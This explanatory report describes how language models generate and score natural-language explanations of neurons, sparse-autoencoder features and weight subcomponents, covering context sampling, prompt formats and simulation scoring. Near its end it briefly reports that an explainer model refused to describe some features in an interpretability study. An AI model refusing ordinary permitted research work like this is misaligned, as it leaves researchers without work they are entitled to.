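# How language models write and test explanations of neural network components from the text that activates them

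## What is being explained, and how the procedure runs

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe what the components of a neural network respond to. A researcher collects passages of text that activate one component and gives them to a language model, which writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model or a program then uses the description to predict how the component behaves on other text, and the description's score is the accuracy of those predictions. OpenAI applied the method to every neuron of a language model in 2023, and other groups have since applied it to millions of components.

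Researchers need such descriptions because the parts of a neural network come from training, and nobody starts with a list of what each part is for. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) contrasts this with a car, whose parts engineers design.

### Tokens, activations and components

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations change with the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

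A neuron is one entry in such a list. It sits in the feed-forward network, the half of a layer that works on each token separately. For each token the neuron takes in a vector x, multiplies it by its own learned weights w, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function f:

a = f(w · x)

In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as active when its activation, a, is positive. A neuron has one activation per token, so a researcher can shade each token by that value to see where in a text the neuron is active.

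The passages that activate a neuron often have no obvious common theme. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the common hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. The model can do this by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. But it makes individual neurons hard to label, and *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes many vague labels to the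 practice of forcing one description on each neuron.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to recover the directions themselves. Their tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a separate small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions f₁, f₂ and so on, out of a large stock:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

The rows of the matrix M are the directions, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts M and b to keep ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁ small. The squared term measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from the original x. The term weighted by α grows with the size of the coefficients, so training pushes most of them to zero. Each direction is an SAE feature, and its coefficient is its activation. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features with an SAE. A larger SAE, for Google's Gemma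 2 9B, has 131,000 features, of which about 51 are active per token on average.

The remaining kind of component, the attention head, moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and draws more from those with higher weights. Feldhus and Kopf cite heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, heads that follow grammatical dependencies and heads that pick out rare words. Because a head produces a grid of weights over pairs of tokens, an explanation has to state which tokens attend to which. Most published work deals with neurons and SAE features, whose activation is a single number per token.

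There are too many of these components to label by hand. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need 25,600 hours, or nearly thirteen working years, to label them all. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. Labeling those at the same pace would take more than 600 working years. OpenAI suggested that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. Labels written by people would also still need to be tested.

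### The three steps

The network under study is called the subject model. The procedure usually also uses an explainer model and a scorer model, which can be the same language model.

The subject model first reads a large body of text while a program records where each component is active. An activating context is a stretch of text in which the component is active on at least one token. In OpenAI's 2023 study, the subject model read 50,000 passages, and the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly went on to the next step, according to a walk-through by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*. Later work uses much more text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded SAE features over 10 million tokens.

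Next, the explainer receives a selection of these contexts, with some indication of which tokens were active and how strongly, and writes a candidate explanation. In the basic procedure, it receives no other information, such as weights or the component's effect on the subject model's output. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a real feature whose contexts include the phrases "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Their explainer described it as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", often with a sense of return or reversal.

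The scorer then receives the candidate explanation and held-out contexts that the explainer was not given, but not the true activations. It predicts where the component is active. In OpenAI's version, it predicts an activation strength for every token, and the correlation between predicted and true activations is the simulation score. Paulo and colleagues also use simpler tests, in which the scorer only distinguishes activating from non-activating text.

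A low score can have several causes. The component may follow no pattern that fits into a sentence, or the explainer may have missed a pattern that exists. The scorer can also misapply a good explanation; Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores on average than the smaller Llama 70B did. The score depends on the component, the explainer and the scorer together, though people usually read it as a measure of the component or its explanation alone.

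### From image captions to sparse features

Descriptions of this kind came to language models from computer vision. Older automatic methods for vision neurons chose a label from a fixed list, so they could not report anything that was missing from the list. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with free text. They represented each neuron by the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions marked. People wrote descriptions of such image sets for about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models, three people to a neuron, and a captioning model learned from the results. For a new neuron with image set E, the method looks for the description d with the highest value of

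log p(d | E) − log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those images with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. Subtracting the latter pushes down phrases that fit almost everything. (In practice the subtracted term carries a smaller weight, because at full weight it produced clumsy English.) One of the neurons was active on patches of grass near animals and silent on grass without animals nearby. "Grass" would have been a tempting label for it, and a wrong one.

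Hernandez and colleagues judged their descriptions mainly by how closely they matched human-written ones. In the OpenAI study *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tested each description against the neuron itself. GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL without a training set of human captions, and it also served as the scorer.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the count at about 1,700, only 0.6% of the neurons, and reports many errors even among the top-scoring explanations. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger subject models. They were higher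 with more capable explainer models, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

OpenAI found that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the gap between GPT-4 and the average person with similar data as very small. This suggests that a better explainer would bring limited improvement, and that much of the difficulty came from the neurons themselves. OpenAI found further evidence for this by searching one layer for directions that were easy to explain, alternating between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it. Atkinson and Feucht give the average score of the resulting directions as 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. A high score was to be expected because the search optimised that score, and the result doesn't show whether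 the model uses those directions. But it does show that explainable directions exist in a layer where most neurons are hard to explain.

SAEs find directions without using an explainer, which makes them a fairer test. Cunningham and colleagues ran OpenAI's procedure on SAE features from small language models and found that the features scored well above neurons and above directions from older statistical methods, although the advantage nearly disappeared in the final layer. Scores for individual labels varied widely. Among the first five features in one layer, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, below the zero that indicates no relation.

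SAEs also multiplied the number of things to explain, which made cost a concern. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the work by Paulo and colleagues, estimated in 2024 that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Small projects now run the procedure routinely. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports explaining 540 features for about $50, including $45 for scoring. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, has an explanation type called *oai_token-act-pair*, which is OpenAI's 2023 method adapted to newer models. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes sampling, describing and simulating as the typical sequence, and uses labelled features to build detectors of machine-written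 text that people can inspect. *SAEExplainer* (2026) argues that, with feature collections running into the millions, the bottleneck has moved from finding features to explaining them faithfully.

### One component, two candidates, three claims

Leo Gao, a researcher on OpenAI's 2023 study, found a neuron that was active at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues later used it to warn that an explanation covering every instance of "stop" gets a high score even though the neuron is inactive for most of them.

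The running example is a simplified version of this neuron. The component is active on "stop" only after a negation, and an explainer has produced two candidate explanations: A, "the word stop", and B, "stop after a negation". All numbers for this component in this report are invented.

| Context | True activation on "stop" | Candidate A predicts | Candidate B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop now | 8 | active | active |
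| She won't stop calling | 7 | active | active |
| The bus will stop here | 0 | not correct: active | correct: not active |
| They walked to the river | no "stop", no activation | not active | not active |

An explainer given only activating contexts gets only rows like the top two, and both candidates fit them. The river sentence does not help either, since neither candidate predicts activation there. Only the bus sentence distinguishes A from B. A context like this one, which resembles the activating ones but does not activate the component, is called a hard negative.

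Whether an explanation is wrong depends on what it claims. Huang and colleagues distinguish the claim that a neuron is active on all and only the text an explanation describes from the claim that the neuron has a causal role in the model's output. The first claim can be split into two, that the neuron is active on all the text described and that it is active on no other text. An explanation can be right about some of these three claims and wrong about others.

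Each candidate description predicts that the component is active wherever the description applies. Suppose a collection of text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 100 of them after a negation. Candidate A predicts activity at all 1,000 occurrences and is wrong about 900, while candidate B predicts activity only at the 100 that follow a negation and is right about all of them.

The claim that the component is active only when the description applies concerns all the text that the description leaves out. Here A does as well as B, because every activation falls on the word "stop". A narrower candidate, "stop after don't", would fail because it misses "won't stop". This claim is especially risky for polysemantic components. If the component were also active on the names of railway stations, B would still describe its behaviour on "stop" correctly, but it would be an incomplete account of the component,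 and the four contexts above would not reveal this.

Neither candidate describes what the component does to the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences, and the activating contexts would look the same either way. To tell such possibilities apart, a researcher has to change the component's activation and watch the output. For the "stop" component, the researcher could set its activation to 8 while the subject model reads "The bus will stop here" and check which next words become more likely. If none do, B may be right about every activation and still describe something that the model does not use at that point.

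## Choosing the contexts and prompting the explainer

The explainer in the "stop" example could have chosen between its two candidate explanations if its prompt had included the bus sentence. Before running an explainer, a researcher has to pick a corpus, cut passages out of it, decide how many to show, and mark the active tokens. Each of these choices can change the explanation.

### The corpus and the window

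The corpus determines which components can get an explanation. Paulo and colleagues took 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus, and ran them through Gemma 2 9B in batches of 256 tokens. In the SAE with 131,000 features, 15% of the features in an average layer were never active, and 30% were active at most 200 times. With text from the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's own training data, only 1% were never active. Longer batches of 1,024 tokens reduced the share of features that were never active from 15% to 5%. A smaller SAE for the same model had fewer rare features, which suggests that the larger one had learned more patterns that occur only in particular kinds of text.

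Among features that were active often enough, the corpus made little difference to how well the typical explanation scored. Paulo and colleagues measured this partly by detection, a test in which the scorer says whether a whole context activates the feature. The median detection score was 0.74 for RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 for the Pile, where chance is 0.5. Scores for individual features are much less stable than these medians. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the corpus and the random draw of examples affect scores more than the design of the SAE does.

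The held-out contexts should come from different documents than the contexts shown to the explainer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for explaining and scoring, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. Two contexts from the same article may share names and phrases, so an explanation that only describes the article's topic, based on one context, could pass a test on the other.

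The explainer usually sees a short window of text around the active token. Paulo and colleagues used 32 tokens, with the active token at any position in the window. A window cut this way can start at "stop" and leave out the "don't" before it that accounts for the activation. Centring the window on the peak, the token with the highest activation, guarantees some text on both sides unless the passage begins or ends there. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes Neuronpedia's versions of the two most common prompts. Both centre the window, one with 64 tokens and the other with 32.

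The text before the peak matters more than the text after it. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so nothing after the peak can have influenced its activation. It therefore makes sense that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses windows containing only the target token and up to 32 tokens before it. But these windows omit the text that follows, which would be useful for explaining a component that helps predict the next word.

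Paulo and colleagues found that small changes to the window length did not affect scores much. They still expected 32 tokens to be too few for features that depend on longer stretches of text, but left those features for later work because longer windows would require either fewer examples or a stronger, more expensive explainer.

A window also makes it hard to see where in a document the peak occurred. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes two components of a small language model that tend to be active just after the first token of a text. The components' automatic labels left this out. Such components seem to be rare. EleutherAI classified fewer than 0.1% of the features in any layer of GPT-2 as responding to position.

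### How many contexts, and which ones

Showing the explainer more contexts improves its explanations up to a point. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, the median detection score was 0.71 with 10 contexts in the prompt, 0.72 with 20, 0.74 with 40, and 0.73 with 60. They chose 40, though many researchers show far fewer.

OpenAI's original procedure used the contexts with the strongest activations. The argument for this is that strong activations are the clearest evidence of what a component responds to. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to the concept behind a feature and are harder to score.

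The argument against using only the strongest contexts is that they can all be of one type. In the running example, the component's activation is 8 after "don't" and 7 after "won't". If the corpus contains twenty instances of "don't stop", those may be the top twenty contexts. The explainer will then probably write an explanation that is too narrow, "stop after don't".

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing contexts on more than 500 SAE features: taking the strongest activations, sampling randomly from all activating contexts, or taking a fixed number from each quantile (equal-sized groups ranked by activation strength). They then scored every explanation on 100 non-activating contexts and 100 activating ones, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths. Besides detection, they used two other tests. In fuzzing, the scorer predicts whether the marked tokens in a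 context are the ones the explanation describes. In the embedding test, a small model measures how similar the explanation and the context are in meaning. The table gives median scores, and chance is 0.5 on all three tests.

| Contexts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Sample from quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

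Explanations from the strongest contexts were better for ruling out text that does not activate the feature but worse for recognising text that does, especially where the activation was weak. The differences between the medians are small compared with the differences between features. With the strongest contexts, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.64 to 0.83. The embedding test reverses the order of the medians.

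The test also favoured the broader samples, because its own activating contexts came evenly from the whole range. EleutherAI noted about a similar result of its own that scores should rise when the examples used to write explanations and those used to test them come from the same distribution. Paulo and colleagues add that testing only on the strongest contexts would have hidden the weakness of explanations written from them. The strongest contexts may therefore suit someone who wants to know what a strong activation means, but a claim about every activation needs a broader sample.

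Two features from the study show how either choice can fail. Given the strongest contexts, the explainer described one feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A sample from the whole range also contained "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", a television character, and the resulting broader explanation raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The other feature responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers. The explainer identified this from the strongest contexts, and its explanation scored 0.89. Given a sample from the whole range, it wrote a vague sentence about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

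Sampling from quantiles remains in use in 2026. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers record each feature's highest activation in every document. They sort the documents into quantile bins by this value, with an extra bin for those where the feature is inactive, and sample ten documents across the bins. They crop each one to 20 tokens on either side of the peak and mark the active tokens. The explainer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, receives the snippets grouped by bin so it can compare strong activations with weak ones. It returns a terse description of at most 20 words, a keyword version and a longer version, and the researchers score only the terse one.

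Quantile sampling does not give extra weight to strong activations. Since every quantile holds the same number of contexts, drawing equally from each gives roughly the same mix of activation strengths as a random sample, with less chance variation. That would explain why the two methods scored so similarly in the table. A feature with mostly weak activations will still get mostly weak examples in its prompt, as may have happened with the food feature.

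A mixed sample shows the explainer both strong and weak activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the activation range. In a full sample of 30, 15 examples come from the top quarter and ten from the bottom two.

A model can also write text that activates the feature, which avoids the corpus search. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) compares the two sources on 512 SAE features, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the explainer. The scorer recognised 38% of the held-out activating contexts when the explanations were based on generated text, against 71% when they were based on corpus text. With the explanations from generated text, it also rejected more of the non-activating contexts. Explanations from the strongest corpus contexts have the same bias,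 and the likely reason in both cases is that the explainer sees only examples with high activations. The generated examples were the 16 with the highest activations out of 64.

None of these methods is likely to put "The bus will stop here" into the prompt. Adding non-activating contexts could help, but random ones seldom do. Paulo and colleagues note that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the corpus, so a random inactive context will probably be about something unrelated, like the river sentence. Hard negatives therefore have to be searched for, for example by taking contexts that activate a feature with a similar direction but not the feature under study. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this to test explanations, but not to write them. Paulo and colleagues compared only ways of choosing activating contexts, so their results don't show how much hard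 negatives would help an explainer.

### Two ways to write the same context

Once the contexts are chosen, the prompt has to show where the component is active. OpenAI's format lists every token with its activation, on a scale where 10 is the component's highest activation anywhere. If the highest value for the "stop" component is 8, the first context from the running example looks like this:

```
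Please     0
 don       0
't         0
 stop     10
 now       0
```

On this scale, the 7 for "won't stop" becomes a 9. Neuronpedia's version of the prompt then repeats the list without the zeros and ends with an unfinished sentence, "the main thing this neuron does is find", for the explainer to complete.

The other common format leaves the text intact and puts delimiters around the active tokens:

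```
Please don't <<stop>> now
```

Paulo and colleagues add the activation of each marked token on a line below the text. This raised both the fuzzing and detection scores by only about 0.01.

The delimited format requires a cutoff for marking a token. Neuronpedia's version marks tokens above 60% of the feature's maximum activation, according to Boggust and colleagues. That suits the strongest contexts, but in a context from a low quantile no token may reach 60%, and the explainer would receive a passage with nothing marked. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, which samples across quantiles, uses a cutoff of 10%. EleutherAI sets the cutoff relative to the highest activation in each example, so every context has at least one marked token. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a judge model to check the quality of features. The judge's prompt marks the peak separately from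 the other active tokens and describes the peak as the primary evidence and the others as support.

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, tested how much the prompt's format matters. They noticed that OpenAI's list takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself and is hard for a person to follow, so they wrote four alternatives and used all five formats to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. The table gives each format's average prompt length and simulation score, with a version of GPT-3.5 as the scorer.

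| Format | Tokens per prompt | Score with GPT-3.5 as explainer | Score with GPT-4 as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token with its activation (original) | 2,338 | 0.172 | 0.175 |
| Plain text, then a list of the most active tokens | 959 | 0.212 | 0.174 |
| Plain text with those tokens in brackets | 886 | 0.189 | 0.174 |
| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.207 | 0.168 |
| Brackets and list, with activation values | 1,360 | 0.197 | 0.172 |

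(The GPT-4 column covers half as many neurons, so the two columns should not be compared with each other.)

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, all four alternatives beat the original, and the plain text followed by a list did best. Adding brackets or activation values to that format made the results slightly worse. With GPT-4, the differences were not statistically significant. Human ratings followed the same pattern when five of the researchers scored explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. The average for GPT-3.5 rose from 3.49 with the original format to 4.31 with the text and list, but for GPT-4 it rose only from 4.37 to 4.40. A weak explainer evidently has trouble reading the long list of numbers. A stronger one can handle it, so the main benefit of a simpler format is that it costs less than half as much.

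Later results are consistent with this, though they are harder to interpret. Boggust and colleagues ran both Neuronpedia prompts on features from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, with GPT-4o mini as explainer and scorer. On GPT-2 features, the delimited format averaged a detection score of 0.86, against 0.79 for the token list, and the gap was about the same on Gemma. But the delimited prompt contained 20 contexts and the token-list prompt only 5, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the format, although a compact format does leave room for more examples. In a smaller test on GPT-2 with the more capable GPT-4o in both roles, the token list improved to 0.83 while the delimited format stayed at 0.86.

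### Worked examples, reasoning and the choice of explainer

Both Neuronpedia prompts use few-shot prompting, in which the model is shown worked examples of the task. Each prompt has three, and each example is a set of contexts with a suitable explanation. Boggust and colleagues count 919 tokens of instructions and worked examples in the token-list prompt, about twice as many as the component's own contexts take up on average.

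The worked examples show the explainer how long and how specific an answer should be. In the token-list prompt the answers are brief, such as "phrases related to community". One answer in the delimited prompt names a token together with its surroundings: "The token "er" at the end of a comparative adjective describing size." An example of this type is useful for a component like "stop", whose explanation has to mention both the word and what precedes it. The explanations that come back differ in the same way, with a median length of 55 characters for the token list and 139 for the delimited format. (Boggust and colleagues also have the explainer answer in a structured language, which needs worked examples of its own.)

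Paulo and colleagues found that asking the explainer to reason step by step did not improve its scores. They had it list some of the active tokens, note what the surrounding texts had in common, and form a hypothesis before writing its explanation. The median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76, detection fell from 0.74 to 0.73, and each explanation took far longer to produce, so they left the reasoning out of their main experiments. EleutherAI had seen the same in earlier tests, where it also gave the explainer activation strengths and the words that a feature makes more likely as output. These additions did not improve scores significantly, and the explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations.

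EleutherAI suspected that the size of its explainer, a compressed version of Llama 3 70B, was part of the reason. Unlike many current models, that model was not trained to reason at length. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues generated their labels with Gemini 3.1 Pro at medium reasoning effort and asked for a short summary of the reasoning with each label. The 2024 results may no longer hold for current models, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not test this by comparing labels written with and without reasoning.

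The benefit of a larger explainer levels off early. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median detection score rose from 0.70 with Llama 8B to 0.74 with Llama 70B, but only reached 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have lowered Claude's score. Explanations written by a person scored 0.74. In 2025, Boggust and colleagues similarly found that replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o left detection unchanged for the delimited format.

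More recently, van der Ben and colleagues swapped Gemini Flash for GPT-4o mini as the explainer and kept the scorer fixed. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. For detection scores, this share was 75% in one subject model and 85% in the other, so a feature that scored well with one explainer usually scored well with the other. When they drew a new random set of activating examples instead, the shares fell to 18% and 7%. The choice of examples therefore affects scores much more than the choice of explainer, at least between models of this class.

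Researchers in 2026 often choose small or mid-sized explainers, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Qwen2.5 32B. This is reasonable for short windows and simple patterns, where larger models have brought little improvement. None of these comparisons tests a small explainer against a 2026 frontier model, and none uses long contexts, where a stronger model would help most. Capable explainers can also refuse more often. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, refused to describe some of the 512 features in the study of generated text.

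### Two meanings of "active"

All of these methods select contexts by the size of the activation, which can be large even where the component has no effect on the output. In their study of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues define "active" in two ways, by the component's response to the text and by its effect on the output.

They explain parts of the model's weights instead of neurons or SAE features. Their method rewrites each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents:

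W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads from one direction, v, and writes to another, u. If x is the vector of activations that enters the matrix, the subcomponent's activation is

a = ‖u‖ (v · x)

This measures how strongly the subcomponent interacts with the text at that point. The factor ‖u‖, the length of u, makes values comparable across subcomponents.

Causal importance is a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. If g is 0, removing the subcomponent, wholly or in part, should not affect the model's output, and if g is 1, removing it should. A separate neural network learns to predict these values. Its training rewards low values, but also scales every subcomponent by a factor between its g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. Some of the factors are random, and an optimiser picks others to change the output as much as possible. A subcomponent therefore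 counts as unimportant only if it can be removed together with any combination of other unimportant ones without changing the output.

The two measures can disagree because later parts of the model may suppress a subcomponent's output. A subcomponent also often responds slightly to text unrelated to its role, because the model's directions overlap.

For the "stop" component, with invented numbers again, the disagreement might look like this:

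| Context | Activation on "stop" | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|
| The band played "Don't Stop Believin'" | 8 | 0.0 |
| Please don't stop now | 8 | 0.9 |
| She won't stop calling | 7 | 0.8 |
| They never did stop | 2 | 0.7 |

The component reaches its maximum activation in the song title, but the model recognises the title by other means and would predict the next word equally well without the component. A researcher who picks the three strongest activations includes the song title and misses "never did stop". One who picks every context with a causal importance above 0.1 gets the three contexts other than the song title. The explainer's prompt would then include a third type of negation, which makes "stop after a negation" the more natural answer.

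Bushnaq and colleagues choose contexts in this second way. For each subcomponent, they take up to 30 random examples with a causal importance above 0.1 and show 20 tokens on either side. The prompt gives the activation and causal importance of each important token, and lists the input and output tokens that most often go with the subcomponent. They instruct the explainer to rely mainly on causal importance and to treat tokens with a high activation but low importance as background. The explainer then writes an eight-word label. They labelled only the 10,000 subcomponents that were important most often, because the rest had too few examples.

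The cutoff of 0.1 made the contexts much more coherent. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a judge model several contexts in which a subcomponent was important and one in which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The judge did far better after they removed the contexts in which the subcomponent had low importance. When the model ran with only the subcomponents above the cutoff at each token, raising the cutoff from zero to 0.1 barely increased its prediction error, from 2.94 to 2.95.

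These importance values are still estimates. The optimiser did moderate damage to the output when given 20 steps to search for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, and destroyed it when given 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not be desirable, but the result shows that these subcomponents can matter when the combination is chosen carefully enough.

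Causal importance is also harder to obtain than activation. A single pass through the corpus records the activations of every neuron or SAE feature, whereas causal importance in this form requires a full decomposition of the model's weights. A researcher could instead set an ordinary neuron's activation to zero and run the model again, but that takes an extra run for every neuron. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses this kind of test, with less computation, to decide which features to explain. It ranks features by how much damage removing them does, then takes the top 100 and a random 100 for comparison. It still chooses the contexts for each feature by activation.

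## Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

An explanation of a component is useful if it lets a reader predict where the component will be active. All the common tests check this, but they require different predictions: the activation on every token, whether a whole context activates the component, or new text that should activate it.

An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI treats an explanation as a classifier that sorts text into activating and non-activating. Recall is the share of activating text that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of covered text that activates the component. In the running example, the broad explanation "the word stop" has perfect recall but low precision, while the narrow "stop after don't" has perfect precision but incomplete recall. A test therefore has to measure both recall and precision to catch both kinds of error.

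### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. A program then pools the tokens from all the scoring contexts and computes the Pearson correlation between true and predicted activations. In the notation of Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, slightly simplified, this is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

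where a is a token's true activation, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true values, and 0 means no linear relation.

Suppose the scorer has read explanation B, "stop after a negation", and makes these predictions:

| | Please | don | 't | stop | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
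| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The averages are 1.6 and 2. The products of the deviations add up to 3.2 + 3.2 + 0 + 38.4 + 3.2 = 48. The squared deviations add up to 51.2 for the true activations and 48 for the predictions, so

r = 48 / √(51.2 × 48) ≈ 0.97

The small loss comes from the 2 on "'t". Halving every prediction would not change the result, because correlation ignores scale. OpenAI's procedure includes a calibration step that rescales the predictions, and Chen shows that this step leaves the score unchanged as long as it keeps the predictions in the same order. But position matters a great deal. If the scorer had put its only 8 on "now" instead of "stop", the correlation would have been −0.25.

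A narrow explanation scores lower when the scoring contexts contain activations it misses. For example, the activation on "stop" is 7 in "She won't stop calling". A scorer using the explanation "stop after don't" predicts 0 there and 8 in "Please don't stop now", so the correlation over the ten tokens in both contexts falls to 0.72. A broad explanation such as "the word stop" is penalized less, which is why EleutherAI considers simulation biased toward recall.

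Predicting a number for every token is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated what each test costs when it uses 100 contexts per feature, at the prices of the time:

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | 100,000 features with Llama 70B | 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
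| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The more efficient form of simulation obtains all the predictions in one pass, from the probabilities the scorer assigns to the tokens in its own prompt. Without those probabilities, the scorer has to write out its predictions one token at a time. Providers of the leading closed models did not offer them, so Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as their scorer instead of GPT-4.

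According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI preferred a more demanding test, which replaces the subject model's true activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the output changes. That test was too resource-intensive to run routinely, and OpenAI found the correlation to be a reasonable proxy.

### Mixing strong and random contexts

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so the scoring set is kept small. Following OpenAI's procedure, Cunningham and colleagues kept the 20 fragments, each 64 tokens long, that activated each feature most strongly. They showed the explainer five of these and used another five for scoring, along with five fragments chosen at random, for a total of 640 tokens. Researchers call this a top-and-random set.

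Random contexts would show more accurately how a component behaves in ordinary text, but a small random sample contains almost nothing to predict. In the large Gemma 2 9B SAE, the average feature is active on only one token in roughly 2,600. If activations were spread independently, ten random fragments of 64 tokens would have about a 22% chance of containing an active token for such a feature. For the rarest 30% of features, the chance is at most about 1%. If the component is never active in the sample, the score is undefined because the true activations don't vary and the formula divides by zero. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by choosing random fragments only from those where the activation varied. Most of these activations are weak, though, so a random sample of this size still provides little information about how a feature behaves when it is strongly active.

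OpenAI also included the strongest contexts because a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers everything it responds to. Atkinson and Feucht explain that top-and-random scores let OpenAI test its method as if that problem had already been solved.

Including the most strongly activating fragments raises the score. OpenAI and Cunningham et al. both got much lower scores from random fragments alone, although SAE features kept their advantage. Cunningham et al. consider random fragments the true test when the sample is large, but they expect small random samples to underestimate the correlation because much of a feature's variation comes from rare, strong activations.

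Part of the increase comes from the contrast between the two groups of contexts. Chen splits the correlation into two terms:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The term with r_w measures how well the scorer picks out tokens within each context, after subtracting the context's average. The term with r_b measures how well it predicts which contexts have high averages. The weight η runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the share of the variation in true activations that lies between contexts. The weight η̂ is the same measure for the predicted activations.

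Suppose a scoring set has ten contexts of five tokens each. Five of the contexts have one token with an activation of 8, and all other activations are zero. Here η is 1/3, so a scorer that recognises the activating contexts but predicts the same value for every token in them scores 0.33 without locating the active tokens. Chen found that predictions of this kind, using each text's true average, would reach 0.288 in the scoring sets for 400 of OpenAI's neurons. That is a sizeable score, given that most of OpenAI's explanations scored poorly.

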